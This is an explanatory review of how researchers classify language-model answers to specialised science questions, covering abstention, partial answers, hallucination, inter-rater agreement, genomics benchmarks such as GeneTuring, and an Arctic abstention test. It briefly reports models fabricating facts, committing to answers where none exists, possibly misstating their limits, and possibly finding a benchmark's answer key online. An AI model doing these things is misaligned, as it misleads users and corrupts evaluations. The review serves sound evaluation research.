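# Admitted ignorance, partial answers and fabrication in language models' answers to specialised scientific questions

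## The kinds of answer and how reviewers sort them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely continuations of the text before it. Chat systems such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions, and the answers read fluently whether or not they are correct. This is a problem for narrow scientific questions because the training text may have held little on the subject and the person asking may have no quick way to check the answer. Several research groups have therefore collected models' answers to specialised questions, asked experts to read them, and sorted the faults into categories. The schemes differ considerably, but most build on a few basic kinds of reply, which a single question can illustrate.

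The question is this: at what temperature does lead become superconducting (lose all electrical resistance), and does a magnetic field change this? The first half asks for a number. The second half is a qualifying sub-question, one that asks under what conditions the main answer holds. Here are four replies, all made up for illustration:

- A full answer: "Lead becomes superconducting at about 7.2 kelvin. A magnetic field lowers that temperature, and above roughly 0.08 tesla lead does not superconduct at all."
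- A partial answer: "Lead becomes superconducting at about 7.2 kelvin." This is right as far as it goes but leaves out the field.
- An admission of ignorance, which the research literature calls abstention: "I don't have reliable information on this, so I can't answer."
- A fabrication, or hallucination: "Lead becomes superconducting at 14 kelvin, and a 1962 series of measurements showed that magnetic fields make no difference." The temperature is wrong and there was no such series.

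OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which fits the last reply well. Other definitions are wider.

An admission of ignorance is a fault only if an answer existed. Declining to give the transition temperature of lead is a false abstention, because any table of superconductors lists it. The opposite fault, false commitment, is a substantive answer where no valid one was available, such as a transition temperature for a compound that nobody has made. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formalises the distinction by representing a piece of knowledge k as the set Q_k of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A particular model lacks k if, for every pair in the set, its probability of producing the answer stays below some threshold ε. If Q_k is empty, nobody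 has the knowledge. The survey also allows for knowledge that a model holds but produces only under some phrasings of the question. A reviewer who reads a single "I can't answer" can therefore check whether an answer existed, but cannot tell whether the model lacks the fact or would have produced it under another wording.

### Replies that fit more than one label

Actual replies often don't fit neatly into one kind. A model may give a disclaimer and then guess, hedge a wrong answer, or falsely state that the information does not exist. Published rules differ on how to classify these replies. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one agreed answer each. They used a model judge (a language model that grades another model's replies) to mark every reply correct, incorrect or not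 attempted. The judge in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) picks exactly one of six labels, including substantive answer, explicit refusal and rejection of the question's premise. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, treats abstention as a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to an expression of doubt. The table applies each set of rules to three more invented replies about lead.

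| Reply | Wei and colleagues | *Does the Model Use the Feature?* | *Know Your Limits* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't answer reliably, but I suppose it is about 7.2 kelvin and a field lowers it." | Correct | Substantive answer | Partial abstention |
| "I think it is 12 kelvin and a field changes nothing, though I may be wrong." | Incorrect | Substantive answer | A form of abstention |
| "Nobody has ever observed superconductivity in lead." | Incorrect | Rejected premise | Abstention by refuting the question |

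The false denial is the hardest of the three to sort, because a denial can also be correct. *HALoGEN* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes questions about invented meetings between historical figures and counts a denial that the meeting took place as an abstention. Reviewers need to know the facts to tell that correct denial from the false one about lead, because the wording doesn't distinguish them.

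These rules handle partial answers worst. Wei and colleagues define a reply as "not attempted" if it omits part of the reference answer (the answer the test treats as correct) without contradicting it. Their worked examples don't always follow this definition. When a model is asked to name Barack Obama's two daughters, giving only one name is marked incorrect, but giving one name and saying it is unsure of the other is marked "not attempted". The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) list incomplete answers as wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, have a "partially correct" grade, but it is for imprecise answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. None of these rules has a suitable grade for the reply that gives lead's transition temperature correctly but doesn't mention the field. That probably matters little for trivia, but it matters more in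 specialised science, where the condition is often what the expert wanted to know.

Tone is not much help in sorting replies either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, once in complete form and once with the key reference removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is some sign of error, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

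### Building a taxonomy by hand

An error taxonomy is a set of defined categories that reviewers use to sort faulty answers. If no existing taxonomy fits, they develop one from the answers.

Reviewers begin by collecting answers to a fixed list of questions, with a reference answer for each where one exists. They should also record the exact prompt, because it can greatly change the mix of replies. In Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate of twelve versions of small open models from 20% to 91%.

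Next comes open coding, in which the reviewers read the answers and describe each fault in their own words. For the fabricated reply about lead, they might write "temperature about twice the true value", "cites measurements that don't exist" and "denies the effect of the field". In axial coding, they then group the notes. The one about nonexistent measurements might join notes about other invented papers and data under "invented source". *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reduced 49 codes to seven categories this way.

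Each category needs a definition and a rule for borderline cases. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) uses five categories: gaps in disciplinary knowledge, misunderstanding of the question, faulty reasoning, factual inaccuracy, and failure to follow the required format. Knowledge gaps and factual inaccuracies look hard to tell apart, because a model that lacks a medical term will often write something false in its place. The reviewer must then guess the cause from the text alone.

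*LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decision-making, has a usable rule for borderline cases. Two experts separately reviewed every answer that fell short of full marks from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 organic synthesis questions, then merged their notes into six categories. If a model proposed a bad experimental method because it had misdiagnosed the problem, they classed the fault as a conflict between evidence and decision, and kept the category for errors of method for independent mistakes. The experts settled these rules while comparing their notes, so they defined the categories using the same answers they sorted into them. Applying the finished definitions to new answers would be a stricter check.

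Definitions of abstention need the same care. Moon scored one model, OLMo 3, by two methods. In one, a model judge classified replies as abstentions based on their content. In the other, a reply counted as an abstention if its first sentence contained an abstention phrase. On a scale where a right answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, the two results differed by 0.309, and the coding of abstentions accounted for 0.273 of that difference.

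Using these definitions, two or more reviewers label the answers again, this time independently and ideally without knowing which model wrote each one. They measure how often they agree and settle disagreements by discussion or a third opinion.

A scheme must also set how many labels an answer can have. If each answer gets only one, the categories add up to 100%, but reviewers need a rule for choosing which fault to record when there are several. Multiple labels keep more detail. The judge in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, records separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. In one experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity of five models to induce abstention. One of them, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88% of its replies, but it also attempted an answer in 60%, leaving only 28% as pure abstentions.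 A single yes-or-no label for abstention would have counted both kinds of reply together. Of the 180 mixed replies, 173 rejected the premise of the question and very few were hedged guesses.

When reviewers can give an answer more than one label, percentages are easy to misread. If they attach 150 labels to 100 faulty answers, and 60 of the labels are "invented source", then invented sources make up 40% of the labels but may appear in 60% of the answers. The experts in LabOPBench assigned 257 labels. The percentages reported there are shares of those labels, averaged with equal weight for each model, not the proportion of answers that contain an error.

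### Agreement between reviewers

Raw agreement overstates how well a scheme works, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them used each label. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 answers into fabrications and admissions of ignorance, each uses both labels half the time, and they agree on 80. By chance they would both choose "fabrication" on 25 answers and "admission" on another 25, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means that the reviewers' agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

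The same 80% agreement can mean much less when one category dominates, as fabrication may do in a set of hard questions. If both reviewers call 90 answers out of 100 fabrications, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

Sadi and colleagues report 92.5% raw agreement between two raters on whether answers were correct, for a kappa of 0.853, which implies chance agreement of about 49%. That kappa is excellent by the usual standards, but the labels were systematically wrong. The rubric told the raters to count a request for clarification as an abstention, and both had been marking such requests as errors. They agreed on all 19 of these requests in the batch they both scored, so the mistake did not lower kappa, which measures whether raters apply the same rule and not whether the rule is the right one. After a later check against the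 rubric, the team relabelled 247 of the 1,420 factual replies.

In the same study, by contrast, the raters' agreement on hedging was low at first, with a kappa of 0.498. They re-read the definitions, scored the column again and reached 1.0. The second figure is hard to trust as a guide to how a new reviewer would label the answers. The team also kept no record of how it settled disputes, and used one rater's labels wherever both had scored. Substituting the other rater's labels changed the main error rates by only about one percentage point or less.

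Researchers also use kappa to check model judges. Moon's judge agreed with the reference labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, a kappa of 0.95, while a simple string-matching rule agreed on 83.8%. One of the two raters behind the reference labels was a language model, Claude, so this is only partly a comparison with human judgement.

### Three denominators

The same labels can give different rates of wrong answers, depending on which questions are counted. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 55 correctly and 27 wrongly, and declines 18. The wrong answers are 27% of all questions, 33% of the 82 it attempted, and 60% of the 45 it did not answer correctly.

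All three rates are in use. OpenAI divides by all questions and calls the result the rate of hallucination. Sadi and colleagues divide by attempted questions, as Wei and colleagues do for their complementary figure, "correct given attempted". The "hallucination rate" of Jackson and colleagues divides by the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it measures something narrower, which is how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the correct one. The next table shows all three rates, calculated from published results. The two OpenAI models, both since superseded, were tested on SimpleQA.

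| Case | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 55 | 27 | 18 | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Complete questions (Sadi and colleagues) | 59.9 | 38.5 | 1.7 | 38.5% | 39.1% | 96% |
| Key reference removed (Sadi and colleagues) | 31.8 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 34.5% | 52.0% | 51% |

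The last two rows come from the same five models and the same questions. When the researchers removed the key reference, errors fell slightly as a share of all questions, rose by a third as a share of attempts, and nearly halved as a share of the questions the models did not get right. All three measures are accurate, but the share of attempts seems the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Because a model can improve that figure by declining nearly everything, it needs to be reported with the number of declined questions.

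How a grader treats partial answers also affects the reported rates. Suppose ten of the 55 right answers in the worked example were only partial. Counting them as wrong raises the error rate among attempts from 33% to 45%. Putting them in a separate category, as Jackson and colleagues do, lowers the "hallucination rate" from 60% to 49%, because the ten replies enlarge the denominator without adding to the errors.

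### Earlier schemes

The first categories came from work on summarising and translating text, where the model has a source document to follow. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the first Ebola vaccine's approval to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, so the term differs from fabrication as defined above.

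A chatbot answering an open question usually has no source document, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) revised the scheme. Its factuality hallucinations conflict with the facts or have no verifiable basis, as when a model claims that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out a "Parisian tiger". Its faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses both divisions, as does *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), which adds a long list of further types, such as confusion about dates, defamation and errors in computer code.

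These schemes sort false or unsupported content and have no obvious place for a reply that declines to answer. This omission matters to the debate over whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio relays a mathematical proof that any computable model h must hallucinate, meaning that for some input s its output h(s) differs from the single correct output f(s). Under that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model must fabricate. OpenAI rejects inevitability because a model can abstain.

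Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In ChatGPT We Trust?*, asked ChatGPT 5,695 questions from ten existing datasets, five times each, and classified reasons for failure separately from reasons for refusal. To classify the failures, they read the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. Invented facts were the most common fault, in 6.8% of answers, followed by careless answers (4.8%), confusion about what a word referred to (3.8%) and lack of knowledge (3.4%). They report a kappa of 0.74 for sorting the questions by topic, but none for sorting these reasons.

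Shen and colleagues counted refusals only on questions that had an answer, so every refusal was a false abstention. ChatGPT's stated reasons fell into four groups: the text did not mention the answer or no option fitted, the question was inappropriate, the answer depended on circumstances, or the model had no knowledge of the matter. "Not mentioned" was the most common reason, ahead of "no knowledge". Shen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have been dishonest about its limits, but this goes further than the evidence. Saying "I don't know" is only one way to decline a question that comes with a passage or a list of options, and the GPT-3.5 version refused an average of only 28.6 answerable questions per run.

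The opposite fault was far more common on questions without an answer. GPT-3.5 recognised 26.6% of them as unanswerable, and GPT-4 recognised 14.3% of a smaller sample. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", which has no known composer, ChatGPT named Mozart, a clear false commitment. But for 356 of the 410 unanswerable questions, the answer was merely missing from an accompanying passage, and a model that drew on outside knowledge might have given a true answer. Both models date from March 2023 and newer ones have long replaced them, so the percentages are of historical interest only.

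## Genomics: 48,000 answers checked by hand

Genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA, is convenient for testing language models because public databases hold agreed answers to many narrow questions. Hou and Ji (2023), in *GeneTuring tests GPT models in genomics*, put 600 such questions to six models and scored 10,800 answers by hand. New Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, fabricated much less than the others, which Hou and Ji attributed to its ability to recognise when it could not answer.

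Their test, GeneTuring, has since grown to 16 tasks of 100 questions each. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried ten model set-ups, recorded three answers from each to every question and marked all 48,000 by hand.

Most of the questions have a short answer. In some, the model has to give a gene's official symbol from an alternative name (an alias) or from its identifier in the genome database Ensembl, such as ENSG00000141510 for the gene TP53. In others, it has to name the chromosome that carries a gene or a SNP, a position where a single DNA letter varies between people. Other questions are about which genes are involved in a disease, whether a gene codes for a protein, and which species a stretch of 100 to 150 DNA letters came from. In two tasks, the model has to write a program that finds the answer.

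The ten set-ups included GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5, Gemini Advanced, GPT-4o with and without web access, and two small models trained on biomedical papers, BioGPT and BioMedLM. The other three could query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). These were two versions of an existing system, GeneGPT, and SeqSnap, which Shang and colleagues built on GPT-4o. Newer models have long replaced all of these, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing tasks and assessing the marking scheme.

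### Four measures

The markers first decided whether the model had understood each question, meaning that its reply was relevant. The first measure is the share of questions understood. The second, hallucination, is the share of understood questions whose answers scored zero. The third, which Shang and colleagues call "incapacity awareness", is the share of understood questions on which the model admitted it could not answer. These replies received no numerical score. The last measure, accuracy, is the share of all questions whose answers earned full or partial marks.

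Accuracy is a share of all questions, while hallucination and incapacity awareness are shares of the questions the model understands, so the three figures don't add up to 100%. Suppose a model understands 80 questions out of 100, admits ignorance on 20 of them, gets 40 wrong and gets 20 right. Its hallucination is 50%, its incapacity awareness 25% and its accuracy 20%. Accuracy can therefore understate how well a system does on the questions it understands. The slim version of GeneGPT had 70% accuracy at retrieving the DNA sequence from a given location, but it understood only 74% of those questions, so it was right on about 95% of the ones it understood.

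Every question in GeneTuring has a reference answer, so every admission of ignorance is strictly a false abstention. But Shang and colleagues treat admissions as a good sign because they alert the user to look elsewhere. That seems reasonable for a model that has no access to the relevant data. However, without unanswerable questions, the test can't measure how often a model makes a false commitment.

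### Marks for partial answers

Several tasks allow partial marks. For aliases, and for picking gene names out of a sentence, the score is the Jaccard index, which compares the set of names in the reference answer (R) with the set in the model's answer (M):

J = |R ∩ M| / |R ∪ M|

The score is the number of gene names that appear in both the reference answer and the model's answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference answer is genes A and B and the model answers B and C, the score is one third, because only B of the three genes is in both answers. If a sentence contains no gene names and the model finds none, the score is 1.

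Questions about diseases are scored differently, by the share of the reference genes that the model names, with no deduction for wrong genes. The next table shows the same answers scored under both rules.

| Model's answer (reference: A and B) | Jaccard index | Share of reference genes named |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C and D | 1/2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

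Neither rule separates partial answers from fabrications. Under the Jaccard index, an answer that leaves out B gets the same score as one that names both genes and adds two false ones. Under the disease rule, the two false genes don't lower the score, so a model could get full marks by listing every gene it can name. The hallucination measure doesn't count the false genes in either case, because it includes only answers that score zero.

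In other tasks, an answer can earn half marks. If the DNA came from a mouse, naming a broader group that includes mice scores 0.5. So does writing a program that runs and searches a relevant database but returns the wrong chromosome. Shang and colleagues define accuracy as the proportion of scores of 1 or 0.5, so this program counts as accurate, while simply stating the wrong chromosome counts as a hallucination. Read literally, the definition also leaves out the answer that scored one third, which is neither accurate nor a hallucination.

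### Where models admitted ignorance

Models often admitted ignorance when asked to match a DNA sequence to a chromosome or species. Gemini Advanced replied to one such question that "determining the exact organism from this short DNA sequence alone is not possible". This was a fair answer, since the model had no sequence database to search. SeqSnap, which had one, was 85% accurate on the species task.

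Models rarely admitted ignorance when asked to convert an Ensembl identifier into a gene symbol. GPT-4o was right 99% of the time with web access but wrong 99% of the time without it, usually because it supplied an incorrect symbol. Shang and colleagues don't explain why models admitted ignorance much more often when asked about DNA sequences. Perhaps models treat a long string of letters as a job for specialised software and a request for a symbol as an ordinary factual question.

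Web access also cut errors sharply on gene aliases and gene locations. It barely helped on the two SNP tasks, which involve identifying a SNP's chromosome and its associated gene. GPT-4o got almost every SNP location wrong without web access. Shang and colleagues suggest that gene names are common on the web, while many SNPs are rare variants with little or no information online.

The last part of that explanation is doubtful, because the reference answers came from the NCBI website. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that search engines don't usually index specialised databases, which better explains why New Bing's web search missed the information. In the original test, New Bing scored 0.00 for the gene associated with a SNP and 0.01 for a SNP's location. GeneGPT, which queried the database directly, scored 1.00 on the first task and at least 0.98 on the second. SeqSnap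 later got every question right on both.

The SNP results also suggest that an online answer key probably doesn't explain the 99%, since a key would have helped with SNPs as much as with gene names. GPT-4o could in principle have found one, because the original questions and answers are in GeneGPT's public code. For that reason, Hong and Trejo Banos (2025), in *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)*, told models not to search the web when answering unaided.

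### The overall score

To rank the set-ups, Shang and colleagues averaged the scores after changing every zero to −1. In this average, admissions of ignorance and replies that showed the model had misunderstood the question counted as 0. Guessing instead of admitting ignorance therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. A model with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones scores −0.20, while a model with 30 right answers and 70 admissions scores 0.30.

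On this scale, SeqSnap came first, followed by GPT-4o with web access and GeneGPT. GPT-4o without web access, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced had similar scores, well behind the other three.

The penalty is a sensible way to reward honesty, but it works unevenly. Two tasks have only two possible answers: whether a gene codes for a protein, and whether a given protein switches a gene on or off. Guessing at random on these earns 0 on average, the same as admitting ignorance. On tasks with partial marks, a model that names one of a disease's ten genes scores 0.1, however many false ones it adds, while one that names only false genes scores −1.

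### How far to trust the marking

Shang and colleagues describe hallucinations as "seemingly correct but actually false answers", but they count a broader range of errors. A program that doesn't run scores zero, although the user will discover the problem as soon as they try it. Some of these programs called functions that don't exist, which is closer to fabrication, but others misused real software libraries. When the task is to translate a gene's DNA into the protein it codes for, the whole sequence has to match exactly, so one mistake among several hundred letters also counts as a hallucination. A tentative wrong answer scores the same as a confident one.

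The wording of the prompts probably reduced the number of admissions in some tasks. For the programming questions, every set-up except GPT-4o with web access received the instruction "Only generate Python programming code, do not provide any explanation". A model that obeyed could not say it was unable to help. BioGPT and BioMedLM had to complete sentences such as "The official gene symbol of … is", which are also more likely to produce a name than an admission. Low incapacity awareness in these cases is weak evidence of whether a model would admit ignorance if asked normally.

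Shang and colleagues don't say in the article who marked the answers or how many markers there were, and they report no inter-rater agreement. This matters little for answers such as chromosome numbers, but more where markers had to judge whether a reply was relevant, whether it amounted to an admission of ignorance, or whether a description of gene function "partially matched" the reference. The researchers have published all the answers and scores, so others could re-mark a sample and measure the agreement.

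The number 48,000 also makes the evidence look larger than it is, because it counts three answers from each of ten set-ups to the same 1,600 questions. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but reveals little about how it would do on other questions. Each task has only 100 questions, so for a model that gets about half of them right, the sampling error is roughly ten percentage points either way.

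Some reference answers are doubtful too. *Beyond GeneGPT* (Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2025) examined errors on the original questions. One question asks for the official symbol of TFA, which is both an official symbol and an alias for another gene. Another asks about GalNAc-T4, and the accepted answer, POC1B-GALNT4, depends on capitalisation. A model that ignored the capitals answered GALNT4 and was marked wrong. The enlarged test also draws aliases at random from NCBI's records, so it may contain similar cases.

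### Automatic marking and "no right answer"

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, object that hand marking is hard to reproduce and to extend to more genes and models. They generated more than 540,000 questions from database records on over 190,000 human genes, and tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710. A program marked all the answers. Because models may favour an option for its position in the list, they repeated each multiple-choice question with the correct option in every position, giving 9,010 test items per model.

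They also added questions that GeneTuring lacked, in which the correct option is "no right answer" because the database records no synonym or chromosome location for the gene. Tests in Arctic science and microbiology use the same device. Choosing any other option on these questions counts as hallucination. Larger and newer models generally hallucinated less than smaller and older ones from the same family, and most models did better on synonyms than on chromosomes. Among the eight strongest models, GPT-4o hallucinated least, although the newer GPT-5 had a higher overall score across all the tasks (61.9 against 56.1).

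This measures false commitment directly, but under easier conditions than an ordinary conversation. The correct reply is already on the list, so the model doesn't have to decline unprompted. A model that chose "no right answer" every time would get a perfect score on these questions. The reference answers are also a problem, because every gene has a location in the genome, and a blank in the database means only that nobody has recorded it. If a model happened to choose the true chromosome, the program would still mark it as hallucinating.

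Huang and colleagues handle partial answers better than GeneTuring does. For questions with several correct options, they report precision (the share of the model's choices that are correct) separately from recall (the share of the correct options that it chose). Precision was almost always higher, so the models more often left out correct items than added wrong ones. The Jaccard index doesn't distinguish between these two errors. Because the models were choosing from a list, this result doesn't show how many items they would invent in an open answer.

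The program defines hallucination differently when models have to describe a gene's functions using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. It counts any term it can't match to the official list as a hallucination. A correct function in unofficial wording could therefore count as one, while an official term that is wrong for the gene would not. By this measure, hallucination rose and recall fell when the researchers supplied abstracts of papers about the gene. Huang and colleagues suggest that models used phrases from the abstracts instead of translating them into official terms, so part of the rise may reflect wording rather than incorrect claims about the gene.

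### Systems that query databases

Other researchers have used GeneTuring mainly to test whether access to databases improves the answers. GeneGPT, the first of these systems, shows a language model a few examples of requests to NCBI. When the model writes a web address followed by an arrow, a program pauses it, fetches the result and adds it to the text. The model then continues, making further requests if necessary, until it gives an answer. On nine of the original tasks, GeneGPT averaged 0.83, compared with 0.44 for New Bing and 0.12 for ChatGPT.

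Later systems divide the work between several components. Chen and colleagues built one from openly available models, with separate parts for choosing a database, making the request and checking the result. Hong and Trejo Banos used a prewritten plan for each type of question and found that models with only 7 to 10 billion parameters could score 88% to 97%. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Abedini, Shami and Silvello, 2026) queried several databases at once. *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) combined NCBI requests with a local copy of the human genome and ran the enlarged test with six models.

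| System | Questions | Marking | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneGPT (Jin and colleagues) | 450 | Exact match, with some partial marks | 0.83 |
| OpenBioLLM (Chen and colleagues) | 450 | Similar, with a model judge for some tasks | 0.85 |
| Nano Bio-Agents (Hong and Trejo Banos) | 450 | Similar, with minor changes | 0.98 |
| GenomAgent (Abedini and colleagues) | 450 | More detailed partial marks for DNA positions | 0.93 |
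| GeneGenie (Abdelsalam and colleagues) | 1,600 | Exact match | 0.72 |

These averages can't be used to rank the systems, because GeneGenie was tested on seven more tasks than the others and small changes in marking have large effects. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt GeneGPT with the model Qwen 2.5, it matched 45 of 50 DNA sequences to the right chromosome but none to the reference position. They gave each of those 45 answers half marks, for a score of 0.45. The enlarged GeneTuring requires only the chromosome, so the same answers would score 0.90 there. The positions didn't match largely because NCBI often returns coordinates from a different version of the human genome, so the model was not necessarily wrong.

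The comparison between GenomAgent and GeneGPT has a similar problem. Abedini and colleagues say they applied their new partial marks to both systems, but the averages they list for GeneGPT are identical to those Jin and colleagues published under the old rule. Abedini and colleagues also give the new marking as one reason for GenomAgent's large gain on DNA alignment. At least part of GenomAgent's lead may therefore come from the change in marking.

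GeneGenie shows the largest gain from databases. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,158 of the 1,600 questions correctly, while the best model without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 253. The true gap is probably smaller, because the marking required an exact match and GeneGenie gave its models strict rules about format, such as using common names for species. The unaided models received only the question, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence could be marked wrong. Two model judges, which could allow for differences in wording, still scored the database versions over four points out of ten higher on average, so most of the improvement is likely to be real.

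Exact matching may also explain GeneGenie's worst result, a median score of 8% on whether a gene codes for a protein. Random guessing would score about 50%. A score so far below chance suggests that something was reversing or rejecting correct answers, though Abdelsalam and colleagues blame ambiguous database records and weak prompts. In the original test, Jin and colleagues had to convert "yes" and "no" into "TRUE" and "NA" for this task before comparing them with the reference answers. If GeneGenie's marking omitted a similar step, it would have rejected many correct replies.

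Access to a database helps only if the system consults it. SeqSnap came first in Shang and colleagues' ranking but scored 0 on converting Ensembl identifiers in the comparison by Abdelsalam and colleagues. Its published workflow sends questions about DNA sequences and SNPs to NCBI but includes no such step for gene names. GPT-4o presumably answered those from memory, and the result was the same as when it had no tools.

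The newer studies sort errors by cause and mostly no longer record whether the system admitted that it couldn't answer. Jin and colleagues sorted GeneGPT's errors by hand into five categories: choosing the wrong database, making a faulty request, misreading the result, receiving a result without the answer, and other. In all 17 of its errors on gene location, the result didn't contain the answer, and Chen and colleagues found 17 errors of the same kind in their own system. The right reply in these cases would have been to admit ignorance, but neither count shows how often the systems did so and how often they named a chromosome anyway.

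## Arctic and microbial questions with no right answer

GeneTuring can't show how models behave when no valid answer is available. Researchers have studied this mainly by removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question or by asking about something that doesn't exist.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They drew 194 questions, called ArcticQA, from research papers about the Arctic and put each question to eight models in two versions. Both versions had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". In the first version, one of the four answers was correct. In the second, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one and changed nothing else.

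ArcticAbstain presents each question in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one without it. It counts abstaining on the first as a false abstention and choosing any of the four answers on the second as a false commitment. Both versions are needed because an abstention rate alone can't distinguish a model that abstains because the right answer is missing from one that abstains often on every question.

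Earlier benchmarks showed that models were unreliable at this. Wilcox and colleagues cite AbstentionBench (2025), a broad collection of unanswerable questions, as evidence that training models to reason can make them more likely to answer anyway. They also cite Bingbing Wen and colleagues (2024), who altered the text that accompanied questions in biomedicine and computer science and found that abstention varied with the model and the type of question. Arctic research adds another difficulty because many of its findings hold only for a particular place, season or population, so an answer can be plausible in general but wrong under the conditions in the question.

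### How the Arctic questions were made

A keyword search found 84,829 papers, and a filter based on their catalogue data left 4,420. The researchers then assessed the full texts. Studies on land had to come from north of the Arctic Circle, and studies at sea from a fixed list of Arctic waters.

For each question, one language model picked out a paper's main finding and the passage supporting it. Another wrote a question that stated the necessary conditions and had this finding as its answer. To test the question, a model answered it from the passage without seeing the original answer. A separate check then compared both answers with the source.

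To write the wrong options, a model altered a number, category, direction of change or similar detail in the correct answer. A separate check kept an option only if the paper contradicted it under the conditions in the question; a lack of support in the paper was not enough. Suppose a paper reports that the ice on a lake now melts earlier than in the 1990s. "It melts later" would be a valid wrong option, but "wind breaks it up" would not, unless the paper ruled that out. This rule is good because, if a "wrong" option happened to be true, a model that chose it would be counted as committing to a false answer.

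### What the eight models did

Each model answered both versions of every question three times at a high reasoning setting, which gives 9,312 responses. The first three columns below are published figures, and the last two are approximations calculated from the published scores using a method explained in the next part.

| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Rise (points) | Right, option present (derived) | Wrong, option present (derived) |
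|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 34% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 31% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 40% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 45% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 55% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 57% | 37% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 57% | 42% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 52% | 48% |

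When the correct option was present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for Terra to 63.0% for Astra, two models from the same company. Removing that option raised abstention for all eight models, but only by 5.05 percentage points on average, whereas a model that could identify every correct answer would have gone from 0% to 100%.

Wilcox and colleagues tested whether each rise could be due to chance and corrected for making eight comparisons. Only the rises for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra were statistically significant (adjusted p-values of 0.0008 and 0.0011). The other six models may still have reacted slightly, since 194 questions are too few to detect a small change reliably.

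### What the scores measure

The scoring starts from five counts. The next table gives approximate figures for two of the models, per 100 responses to each version.

| Count | Correct option | Response | ChatGPT Astra | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ | Present | Right answer | 34 | 57 |
| N₂ | Present | Wrong answer | 3 | 42 |
| N₃ | Present | False abstention | 63 | 0 |
| N₄ | Removed | False commitment | 26 | 98 |
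| N₅ | Removed | Appropriate abstention | 74 | 2 |

Wilcox and colleagues calculate six measures from these counts, where N is the total number of valid responses:

- Abstention accuracy = (N₁ + N₅) / N
- Abstention rate = (N₃ + N₅) / N
- Abstention precision = N₅ / (N₃ + N₅)
- Abstention recall = N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅)
- Abstention F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Reliable accuracy = N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₄)

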